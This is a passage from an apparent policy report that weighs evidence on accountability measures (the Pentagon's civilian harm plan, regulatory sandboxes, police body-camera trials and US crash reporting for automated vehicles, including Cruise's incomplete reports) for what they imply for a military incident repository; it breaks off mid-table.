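In March 2024 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effect on civilian harm. Some officials working on the plan had told the auditors they did not know what would count as improvement. The department rejected the recommendation. One official argued that setting such goals was infeasible, according to Marine Corps Times (2024). The main problem for an evaluator therefore predates the cuts. Even if the plan had run its full course, the Pentagon would have known how many of the 133 actions it had completed, but not whether they had saved lives or made commanders more accountable.

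The unfinished reform offers evidence about what such a programme needs. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that slow civilian hiring delayed the work in many parts of the department, and that the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. Offices reported their own progress in a tracking tool whose data one official called incomplete and inaccurate. Policy officials refused to let the inspectors use the tool or watch a committee meeting. These findings do not show whether the reforms reduced harm, but a ministry planning a pilot could learn from them to hire its investigators before the pilot begins and to give evaluators a right of access.

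Removing a rule can help show whether it reduced harm. If harm falls when the rule begins and rises again when it ends, coincidence is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single change. This test requires the rule to have been fully in force for a time, and conditions before and after its removal to be similar. The Pentagon's reform met neither requirement. The data system never entered service, and many commands were still training their staff when the cuts began.

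The number of American strikes also changed over the period. Airwars recorded 441 declared strikes in 2021 and at least 36 in 2022, the year the plan was published, so the low death toll in the plan's early days was partly due to reduced bombing. Then, within weeks of the proposals to cut the programme, the United States began a campaign of 339 strikes in Yemen. At about the same time, the Army announced that it would make some training in the laws of war optional, according to The Intercept (2025). The surge in deaths is consistent with the view that the cuts made American strikes more dangerous, but it could also be due, wholly or partly, to a heavier campaign, different targets and a defence secretary who put "lethality" first.

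Official figures are even less suitable for the comparison, because the cuts removed many of the people who produced them. In May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran, where Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. The number of investigations is a poor measure of harm because it can fall when the military loses the means to check, even if its forces are no more careful.

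The Pentagon could have learned more from the cuts by removing teams from a few commands at a time, in random order, while keeping the data system running everywhere. Even then, most commands had not recently carried out any strikes, so the result would have depended on the few that had.

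## Regulatory sandboxes for finance and AI

The Pentagon's civilian harm programme lost most of its staff before anyone had agreed how to measure its success. Financial regulators have much more experience running trials with scheduled start and end dates. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than 50 countries have followed. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who took it from clinical drug trials. The FCA adopted the small scale and close supervision of those trials but did not include a control group.

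### How the UK scheme works

Suppose a start-up has built an app that moves customers' spare cash every night to whichever savings account pays the most. To enter the sandbox, the start-up has to show the FCA that the app falls within the financial services the FCA regulates, is genuinely new, and would benefit consumers. It also has to show that it needs a sandbox to test the app and is ready to start testing. In the first year, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 ran a test.

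The start-up and the FCA then agree on a plan that sets the length of the test, the number of customers and the safeguards for them. The plan might allow 500 customers for six months. If the firm has no licence, the FCA can grant a restricted one that covers only the test. It can also waive some of its own rules, explain how a rule applies to the app, or promise not to take enforcement action over conduct it has agreed to in advance. An FCA official follows the test throughout.

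At the end of the test, the firm reports its results and either winds the service down or asks the FCA to lift the restrictions so that it can sell to everyone.

Hilary Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On*, describes research by Doug Sarro, a Canadian law professor, on provincial regulators who admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to a sandbox. The regulators kept supervising the platforms with sandbox tools long after the platforms had nominally left. They also tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from ordinary securities trading or had already harmed enough customers to attract public attention.

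### The evidence after a decade

The best-known study is by economists at the Bank for International Settlements. Firms entered the FCA's sandbox in successive groups, so the economists could compare those that had entered with those that had not. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. The economists also reported benefits for survival and patenting. In another study, Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo linked sandboxes to more venture capital for financial start-ups.

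These are real benefits, but as Allen points out, the economists could not rule out that investors were responding to the FCA's approval of the firms it selected rather than to the test. In that case, the FCA could have produced much of the effect by publishing a list of firms it liked, and the rejected firms might have found it harder to raise money.

Allen found almost no evidence on whether sandboxes improved regulation. In its 2017 assessment, the FCA mostly listed gains for innovators, such as getting products to market sooner. It also claimed success in protecting consumers, partly because its staff had worked with firms on tailored safeguards. This is evidence that the safeguards existed, but not that fewer customers lost money.

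Allen has long criticized sandboxes and doubts that most financial technology deserves special encouragement. But the gap in the evidence does not depend on Allen's opinion, since the economists also cautioned that their results did not show that sandboxes benefit society overall. The FCA may have learned a great deal that nobody measured, but a scheme meant partly to teach regulators should keep a list of the rules they changed because of it.

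Sandboxes were also expensive. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a UN-backed report in 2019 said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. The report concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. Cross-border trials were even harder to run. An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for its first round, but only two firms reached live testing. Allies running one accountability pilot across several armies could expect similar trouble, because each army has its own law and chain of command.

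Allen also worries that regulators may come to share a firm's view of the risks, or hesitate to pass bad news to other regulators. Officials who have picked a firm and helped it want it to succeed, and most of what they know about its product comes from the firm. This conflict of interest would be sharper in a defence ministry, which buys the weapon, commands the people who use it and would also run the trial.

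### The EU's AI sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. Companies are not required to take part. A developer applies before putting its system on the market and agrees on a sandbox plan with the national authority. The authority gives guidance and supervises the tests, some of which may take place in real conditions. If it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and no effective way to reduce it, it can suspend the test or end the developer's participation.

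The developer leaves with an exit report on what it did and learned. Officials who later check whether the system complies with the Act must take the report "positively into account", but the report does not certify compliance. It becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. The authority must publish at least a summary of its own annual report, which covers incidents and lessons learned and can recommend changes to the Act. This arrangement is better for learning than the FCA's first scheme because it makes the authority responsible for reporting what the trials imply for the rules.

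Few trials have taken place so far. EU member states originally had until August 2026 to set up a sandbox. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that only one of the 27 had a working sandbox in May, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline by a year. According to Marcelin (2026), in the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes*, that sandbox opened in Spain in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidelines that December. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, enacted the delay and allowed the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox.

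In December 2025, the European Commission published draft rules for running the national sandboxes. The rules were still a draft when the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on them in March. The Commission also proposed a non-binding recommendation on 9 September that covers sandboxes in every field. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, called it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed in early December on common principles that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

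The AI Act offers developers much less. Ahern concludes that its relevant provisions probably still apply inside a sandbox, as do consumer protection, equality and privacy law. Ahern therefore doubts that many developers will volunteer, since they would have to show confidential material to a regulator without getting relaxed rules or a presumption that their product complies.

### Liability and fines

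Developers in an EU sandbox remain liable under EU and national law for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. They can, however, avoid administrative fines if they keep to the plan and the conditions of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

For example, a start-up might test software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down people who have taken time off for illness. A rejected applicant could still sue under national discrimination law. If the start-up had kept to the sandbox plan, the AI authority could not fine it under the AI Act. The privacy regulator could fine it for misusing medical data, unless that regulator had actively helped supervise the test and given guidance on compliance. If the start-up had secretly screened applicants whom the plan did not cover, it would lose its protection from fines altogether.

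Other sandboxes also leave liability with the firm. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) compares five of them. The FCA expects firms to compensate customers where appropriate, and Saudi Arabia holds firms responsible for damage to customers. In Utah, a business cannot escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI. Brazil requires some way of compensating consumers but does not make clear who would pay. Only Utah addresses the government's own liability, which it rules out.

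Tran argues that a right to sue the firm may be of little use to victims. In many legal systems a victim has to prove fault, often by showing that the firm broke a safety rule. If the regulator has suspended that rule for the trial, the victim may be unable to show a breach. Even where the rule still applies, it can be very hard to establish why an AI system did what it did, and a small start-up may not have the money to pay for widespread harm.

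Tran proposes a state-backed fund that would compensate people without proof of fault, modelled on many countries' programmes for vaccine injuries. The state helped create the risk by approving and supervising the trial, so it should share the cost. Tran supports sandboxes and leaves the design of the fund to each country.

The argument about suspended rules is persuasive for sandboxes that grant waivers, but weaker for EU sandboxes if Ahern is right that the AI Act still applies in them. Even there, a firm that followed official guidance would have a good defense against a charge of negligence. The fund could also make firms less careful, because taxpayers would pay for their mistakes. A government could limit this by recovering the money from any firm that departed from its plan.

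A fund for people harmed by autonomous weapons, modeled on vaccine injury compensation, would work much like Crootof's war torts. A vaccinated person usually has a record of the dose, but victims' families would still have to show whose weapon caused the harm. If a pilot required a launch record for every engagement, the fund could check claims against those records instead of expecting families to find the evidence.

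### The exclusion of military systems

No European army could test such a scheme in an AI Act sandbox. According to the European Commission, the Act does not apply to AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company builds them. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two main reasons for the military exclusion: defence policy has a special place in the EU treaties, and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

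When a system has both civilian and military uses, whether the Act applies depends on the use. If a company sells the same image recognition software to farmers and to an army, the Act covers the civilian product but not the army's use of it. If the police borrow an army surveillance drone, its AI has to comply with the Act for police use.

The second reason in the recital offers limited reassurance because international law, although it binds armies, has no equivalent of the national authority that approves a sandbox plan, supervises the test and can stop it. A defence ministry would have to set up that supervision under national law. It could copy the written plan, the power to suspend and the annual public report from Article 57, even though the article would not bind it.

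### Why the comparison with weapons is limited

Firms joined the FCA's sandbox voluntarily, accepting supervision in the hope of gaining customers, investors and a faster route to a licence. An accountability pilot, by contrast, brings a battalion more paperwork and a greater chance that its mistakes will be discovered. A ministry could offer extra staff or better equipment as an incentive, but those might reduce incidents by themselves, and an evaluator could not then tell how much the rule had contributed.

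The people at risk also have less choice. A customer who dislikes the savings app can close the account and complain to the FCA, but a family living beside a fuel depot cannot opt out of a weapons pilot and may never learn that it is under way. If the ministry offered units lighter testing requirements in exchange for better incident reports, the pilot would be a sandbox, whatever its official name. It could then put such a family at greater risk even if it left the laws of war intact.

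### What volunteers do to the results

Allen observes that regulators learn nothing from sandboxes about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law and so had no reason to apply. Sandboxes also miss firms that claim the law does not cover them. An army that asked for volunteers might likewise learn little about battalions that already kept excellent records, or about those whose commanders insisted that their munitions were only semi-autonomous. Commanders with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer, though an accountability rule most needs to reach them.

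The bias can be large. In an army of 20 battalions that carry out the same number of engagements and report every incident, ten careful battalions might have one incident per 100 engagements and the other ten might have three. If only the careful battalions volunteer, they will have a third as many incidents as the rest even if the new rule has no effect.

Comparing each battalion with its own previous year would remove that error but leave another. Suppose the rule halves incidents only where commanders enforce it, and only the volunteers enforce it. Their rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per 100 engagements, so the evaluator correctly reports a 50% reduction among them. The ministry then extends the rule to the whole army and expects the average rate to fall from 2 to 1, but it falls only to 1.75, a reduction of 12.5%.

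The bias can also make a rule look less useful than it is. If the volunteers already did most of what the rule requires, the pilot will show little change, and the ministry may drop a rule that would have helped elsewhere.

The army could make a fairer comparison by drawing lots among the volunteers, so that five careful battalions adopted the rule and five waited a year. But the result would still apply only to battalions like them. To learn what effect the rule has under reluctant commanders, the army would have to order some of them to follow it.

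## Randomised trials of police body cameras

Some police forces have required officers to wear body cameras that film their encounters with the public, whether or not the officers were willing, and used a lottery to decide when or to whom the rule applied. The rule resembles a duty to log drone launches, since both create a record of what armed officials did that somebody else can examine later. An early trial in California suggested that cameras halved the use of force, but a much larger one in Washington, DC found no detectable effect.

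### The Rialto trial

In Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, researchers randomly chose each week which police shifts would have cameras. The trial ran for a year from February 2012. Officers wore cameras on 489 shifts, when they had to film almost every encounter with the public, and wore none on 499 shifts. All 54 frontline officers took part and worked both kinds of shift.

Because of the lottery, officers could not choose to leave the cameras at the station on Saturday nights, when they might expect trouble. Each group had 71 Saturday shifts.

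Officers used force in eight incidents on camera shifts and 17 on the others. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) summarises this as a reduction of roughly 50%. The numbers are small, however. Twenty-five tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 17 to eight about 11% of the time.

Complaints against officers fell even more steeply, from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it. But comparing the randomly assigned shifts gives no evidence that cameras caused the drop, because two of the three complaints came from shifts with cameras and one from a shift without. Something else that changed in Rialto that year could explain it.

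### The Washington trial

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) randomly assigned individual officers instead of shifts. Of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, 1,189 received cameras and 1,035 did not. The researchers randomised separately within each police district, and within groups of officers with similar backgrounds, so that neither side could end up with most of the officers from the roughest district.

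The researchers published their analysis plan before they had any results, and compared officers over the 212 days after cameras arrived in each district. Most officers complied with the lottery. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each a year, and those without uploaded about 14, presumably on borrowed equipment.

The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, but the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 100 fewer to about 250 more. The trial detected no clear change in use of force, complaints, arrests or court outcomes. It therefore makes a large benefit in Washington unlikely, but it cannot rule out a small one.

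### Why the results differed

Rialto's police chief managed the trial directly, and the force was small enough for the chief to know everyone in it. Officers may have responded partly to the chief's attention, which a camera programme in a force of thousands could not reproduce. Similarly, if an army tested a rule in one battalion under an enthusiastic commander, the results might partly reflect the commander's attention and not hold across the rest of the army.

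The two trials also differed in spillover, meaning the effect of cameras on officers who were not wearing them. In Rialto the same officer might wear a camera on Monday but not on Tuesday, so any restraint learned on Monday could last into Tuesday. That would fit the figures, since total force incidents fell from between 60 and 70 a year to 25, and complaints almost disappeared on both kinds of shift. But a change in the chief's expectations would have had the same effect, and randomising shifts cannot separate the two explanations. The same problem arose in seven later trials that randomised shifts, where complaints fell by 93% with no significant difference between shifts with and without cameras.

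The Washington trial randomised officers instead of shifts, which reduced spillover but did not eliminate it. Officers with and without cameras still attended about a third of calls together. If the cameras had restrained everyone, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups after the cameras were introduced. Yokum and colleagues checked and found no such change.

Spillover cannot explain Rialto's more favourable result, though. It makes the two groups more alike, so it should have hidden an effect more in Rialto than in Washington.

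Another possible reason is that officers used little unjustified force before the trial, which left little for cameras to prevent. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, mention that police departments that adopted cameras early may have differed from later adopters. The Washington results count somewhat against this explanation, because the city's seven districts had substantially different records before the trial, yet cameras made no detectable difference in any of them. However, each district had only a few hundred officers in the trial, so a moderate effect in one could have gone unnoticed.

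### Officers who choose when to record

Both Rialto and Washington told officers when to record, so discretion explains little of the difference between their results. It may explain more of the variation elsewhere. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports ten trials in eight police forces, covering 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. On average, cameras had no effect on officers' use of force, but force fell in some places and rose in others. Assaults on officers were 15% more frequent per arrest on camera shifts, but this was no longer statistically significant without the two smallest trials.

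The trials' rules required officers on camera shifts to film every encounter, with a few agreed exceptions, and to tell people they were being filmed. Many officers did not follow these rules. In their other 2016 article, Ariel and colleagues sorted the ten trials by what officers actually did.

| What officers did | Trials | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on both kinds of shift | 3 | 37% lower |
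| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but followed the rules on the others | 3 | 71% higher |
| Broke the rules on both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

Ariel and colleagues suspect that officers who could choose when to record switched their cameras on when an encounter was already turning hostile, and that this provoked people further. They recommend recording from the start of each encounter and announcing it. But a warning may not always calm people. *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (2026) associates more conspicuous visual warnings on cameras with higher rates of force.

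The comparison in the table is weaker evidence than the ten trials it comes from, because the researchers assigned cameras at random but did not randomly assign discretion over when to record. Police forces with firm supervisors may be better at both enforcing a recording rule and restraining their officers. To find out whether discretion itself does harm, a police force would have to give all its officers cameras and randomly select which of them could choose when to record.

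Some forces are limiting discretion without waiting for such a trial. *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* (Cain, 2026) reports that New South Wales Police promised in June 2026, after a television investigation into excessive force, to make recording mandatory whenever officers use force or a police power. Even if discretion has no effect on violence, it weakens accountability, because officers can leave the camera off when they expect to do something they would rather not explain. An army could largely avoid this problem by having its launch equipment log every activation automatically, but it would still depend on people to record why they chose the target.

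The ten trials also have the weakness that they measured force per arrest, when cameras might change how many arrests officers make. Yokum and colleagues avoided this problem by counting incidents per officer. The same problem could arise in a trial of weapons rules. A brigade that had three incidents in 100 engagements might respond to a strict logging rule by carrying out only 50 engagements, with two incidents. Its incident rate would rise from 3% to 4% even though it had harmed fewer people. An evaluator would therefore need to report both the rate and the total number of incidents.

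### From one city to others

Random assignment makes the comparison within a trial fair, but the result may not hold elsewhere. Even if cameras halved the use of force by Rialto's officers, officers in another city could respond differently. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department rating of programmes, lists unfavourable effects on both force and complaints from a randomised trial in Australia.

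Governments committed to cameras before finding out how typical Rialto was. The Justice Department awarded more than $23 million for camera programmes in 2015, when researchers had completed only a handful of randomised trials. In a survey that year, 95% of large American police departments said they had cameras or intended to get them.

Reviews of many studies give a better idea of what to expect. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 studies. Officers who wore cameras received about 17% fewer complaints and used force about 7% less, though the difference in force could be due to chance. The fall in complaints is hard to interpret, because officers may have behaved better or people may have become less willing to complain about a filmed encounter.

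The most recent review, by Jefferys and colleagues, covers 18 American studies of attempts to reduce police force, ten of them about cameras. On average, force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower with a reform than without one, but neither result was statistically significant. The review estimates that a new, similar study would probably find a change in force between a 35% decrease and a 22% increase. A police department that adopts a reform expecting a large improvement like Rialto's could therefore see force rise instead.

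In two camera trials that randomised officers who had volunteered, force and complaints were 31% lower, a statistically significant improvement. The reduction was 8%, and not significant, in studies where participation was compulsory. This would be consistent with volunteers following a rule more faithfully, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, and both volunteer trials were among the earliest, when officers may have expected supervisors to watch much more of the footage than they did.

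Jefferys and colleagues complain that few studies checked how faithfully officers carried out a reform. Without that information, an evaluator cannot tell a useless rule from one that nobody followed. Washington got it with little effort by counting uploaded videos.

### Whether recordings lead to consequences

Most of these studies test whether officers behave differently when they know a camera is running. Accountability in Bovens's sense is a separate matter and depends on whether the footage helps a forum judge an officer and impose consequences. Cameras could do this even when they don't deter misconduct. If an officer hits a handcuffed suspect despite the camera, an investigator can see what happened. Lum and colleagues concluded that research had not directly addressed whether cameras strengthen police accountability.

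The best evidence since then comes from Chicago, where the police introduced cameras district by district between June 2016 and December 2017. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) compares complaints across the city's 22 districts as the cameras arrived. Investigators dismissed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and upheld more that led to discipline for the officer. The same researchers' article in Route Fifty, *The concrete effects of body cameras on police accountability* (2021), reports a 64% increase in the likelihood of discipline.

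The cameras also seem to have made investigations more equal. Before officers began wearing them, investigators upheld 10% of complaints from Black people and 21% of those from white people. Afterwards, racial differences in the share of complaints that failed for lack of evidence faded away.

Chicago did not assign cameras by lottery, but the staggered schedule helped researchers separate the cameras' effect from that of citywide changes. If investigators across the city had become stricter in 2017, for example, complaints from districts with and without cameras would have been affected alike. Researchers could not use the schedule to separate out a change that coincided with the cameras' arrival in each district, such as a new commander.

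The 64% increase could also partly reflect a change in who complained. Suppose 1,000 people complain in a year and 20 of the complaints lead to discipline. If cameras then discourage 170 people with weak complaints, about the reduction that Lum and colleagues found, the same 20 cases make up 2.4% of complaints instead of 2%. The rate of discipline rises by a fifth even though no more officers are disciplined. That increase is much smaller than 64%, so the footage itself probably helped investigators in Chicago.

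However, the increase started from a very low level. Policing Insight cites figures from a Chicago journalism organisation showing that 2.1% of complaints filed between 2010 and 2016 led to discipline. If the 64% increase applied to that figure, the share would rise to about 3.4%.

In Washington, Yokum and colleagues also tracked whether investigators upheld complaints, and found no detectable effect from cameras. Their trial was less suited to this question than Chicago's because when officers with and without cameras attended the same call, the footage could be used as evidence against any of them. Chicago introduced cameras one whole district at a time, which probably reduced this overlap. An army testing a logging duty would also have to choose between assigning it to individuals and to larger groups, since one operator's log may reveal what a neighbouring unit did.

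Evidence from the courts is also inconclusive. The College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021), a British summary updated in October 2026, reports that a review of 12 studies found no significant overall effect on charges, guilty pleas or convictions. Most of the studies could not establish whether anyone had captured relevant footage or used it in the case. Anyone running a trial of launch records should therefore log each time an investigator opens a record and what the investigator then decides.

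There is even less evidence on redress. Neither the Rialto nor the Washington trial measured whether people wrongly hurt by officers received an apology or compensation. In Chicago, an investigation usually began with a complaint from someone who could normally say where and when the encounter took place. Drone victims' families may not know whose weapon it was, which is another reason to require an inquiry into every incident.

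## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Companies that make or operate automated cars in the United States have to report crashes even if no one complains. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, imposed this duty on a list of named companies through its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The order is a civilian measure similar to the incident repository that senators proposed for the Pentagon in 2026. In the best-known case under the order, the robotaxi company Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its report, and California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the crash.

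### What companies have to report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, as in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay attentive. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave a crash out just because the software handed control back at the last moment.

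NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets two deadlines:

- **Five days.** Companies must report any crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing.
- **The 15th of the following month.** This deadline applies only to automated driving systems. It covers other crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage, and cheaper ones if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

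The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment changed only the filing system (NHTSA, 2021). *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explains that the second took effect in May 2023 and gave companies five days to report less serious crashes. Companies still had to report the most serious crashes within one day and file an update on the tenth. The third amendment, in 2025, dropped the one-day deadline and added the $1,000 threshold. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, was relieved that the order had survived but complained that it did little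 about companies that under-report.

The latest official totals are estimates from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which left the order unchanged in May 2026 and forecast about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for driver assistance. The order named 106 companies at the time. NHTSA expects each report to take about two hours, and even a busy military brigade could probably spare that much time after an incident.

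NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with the company's name, the car's model and a description of the crash. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Outsiders need those details most to judge whether the software was at fault. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more deadly crashes in the federal files but questions how much the public can learn from redacted records.

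### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman on a crossing in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. Employees planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

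Cruise's three main regulators therefore received different accounts:

- **NHTSA.** The dragging did not play on the video call. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon and out of an update on 11 October. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a later settlement with the company, records that Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.
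- **The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.** The DMV complained that Cruise had shown it only part of the video, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown.
- **The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for passenger services.** A Cruise employee told an analyst by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) describes how its staff learned at a meeting on 11 October that the DMV was trying to get a longer video. Cruise sent the commission the full video on 19 October.

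The city's police, fire and transport departments had seen the whole video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise, so the omission could last only until the agencies shared what they knew.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, which also ended the company's right to carry passengers in driverless cars. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Its owner, General Motors, replaced nearly all the managers at Cruise and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune.

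The fines came later and were much smaller. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise offered the utilities commission $75,000 but paid the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million in the September 2024 settlement. That November it paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to suspend the case for three years if Cruise kept to the terms.

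### Why Cruise faced consequences

Cruise paid all three fines for what it had told officials, not for the woman's injuries. That made the cases easier to prove, because officials did not have to show that the software was defective or that an engineer had been careless. NHTSA had asked on its form for the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and officials could compare Cruise's answer with the video. A military could make its incident form just as specific, for example by asking for everything a munition did between launch and explosion.

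The written reports alone would have misled NHTSA. Those filed in October described a Cruise car hitting a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it, and a reader might reasonably have concluded that the car was not at fault. The video contradicted that impression, and someone outside Cruise had a copy within a day. Even so, NHTSA declined in 2026 to require independent checks of companies' reports, arguing that the checks would delay the first warning. It relies instead on police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to catch omissions. That is defensible for city streets, where such sources are plentiful.

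The state's strongest enforcement power was its ability to suspend the permit. The fines totalled about $2.1 million and took between eight and 13 months, whereas the suspension took 22 days and stopped the business. The managers probably would not have lost their jobs over the fines alone.

Outside investigators also obtained an admission that Cruise's own inquiry had not. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that conducted the inquiry, criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" (quoted in Fortune) but concluded that employees had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the video. Ten months later, Cruise accepted a charge that it had filed a false record intending to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns the meetings and the second the written report. But Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and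 none of the regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that General Motors was also the firm's client, and that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. An army that investigates its own strikes could likewise leave out its senior headquarters.

The penalties improved at least a few records. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

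### Why raw counts mislead

Crash reports cover events ranging from scrapes to deaths. In October 2026, a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a pickup truck when the truck's trailer touched its side. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces the report, notes that a passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. This crash counts the same as the one in San Francisco in a simple total.

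The number of reported crashes also depends on the reporting threshold. Before June 2025, a company had to report a crash in which another car bumped its waiting robotaxi and caused $800 of damage but no injuries. It no longer has to, so a fall in reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have or how far those cars travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company could report more crashes than another simply because its cars drive many more miles, or because they send back detailed data that lets it find out about more crashes. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it to the company.

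The two problems can combine, as in this invented example.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 20 million miles | 5 million miles |
| Reportable crashes that happened | 40 | 20 |
| Crashes the company heard about and reported | 40 | 8 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Judged by the number of reported crashes, company A looks five times as dangerous as company B. Dividing by the distance driven removes most of the difference, but A still looks slightly worse, even though B's cars crash twice as often. This is because adjusting for mileage doesn't account for the 12 crashes that B never heard about.

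Researchers can reduce this second error by comparing only crashes serious enough that somebody would probably have noticed them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of crashes involving highly automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of them. They then obtained Waymo's mileage from the company. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The human figure leaves out crashes that police did not record, so Waymo's real advantage may be larger. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash reports by hand will become unsustainable as the number of reports grows.

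Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. In the blog *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, which is critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) counted 950 driver-assistance crashes from January to September 2026 in which air bags deployed, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes increased faster than miles driven. That may be right, but NHTSA has no mileage data to check this against.

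NHTSA acknowledges these limits. It describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it has used the driver-assistance reports in numerous investigations. A single alarming report can be enough to warn of a defect. But NHTSA can also demand mileage, as it did in its settlement with Cruise, which required the company to report miles travelled in each postcode area.

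Better data would still not show whether the reporting requirement has made cars safer, because NHTSA had no consistent crash data from before 2021 and exempted no group of similar companies for comparison. The current version of the order lasts three years, until April 2028, and NHTSA is already planning a permanent regulation.

### What a military repository could copy

| Feature | Crash reporting | Military incident repository |
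|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Named companies | Named units and manufacturers could |
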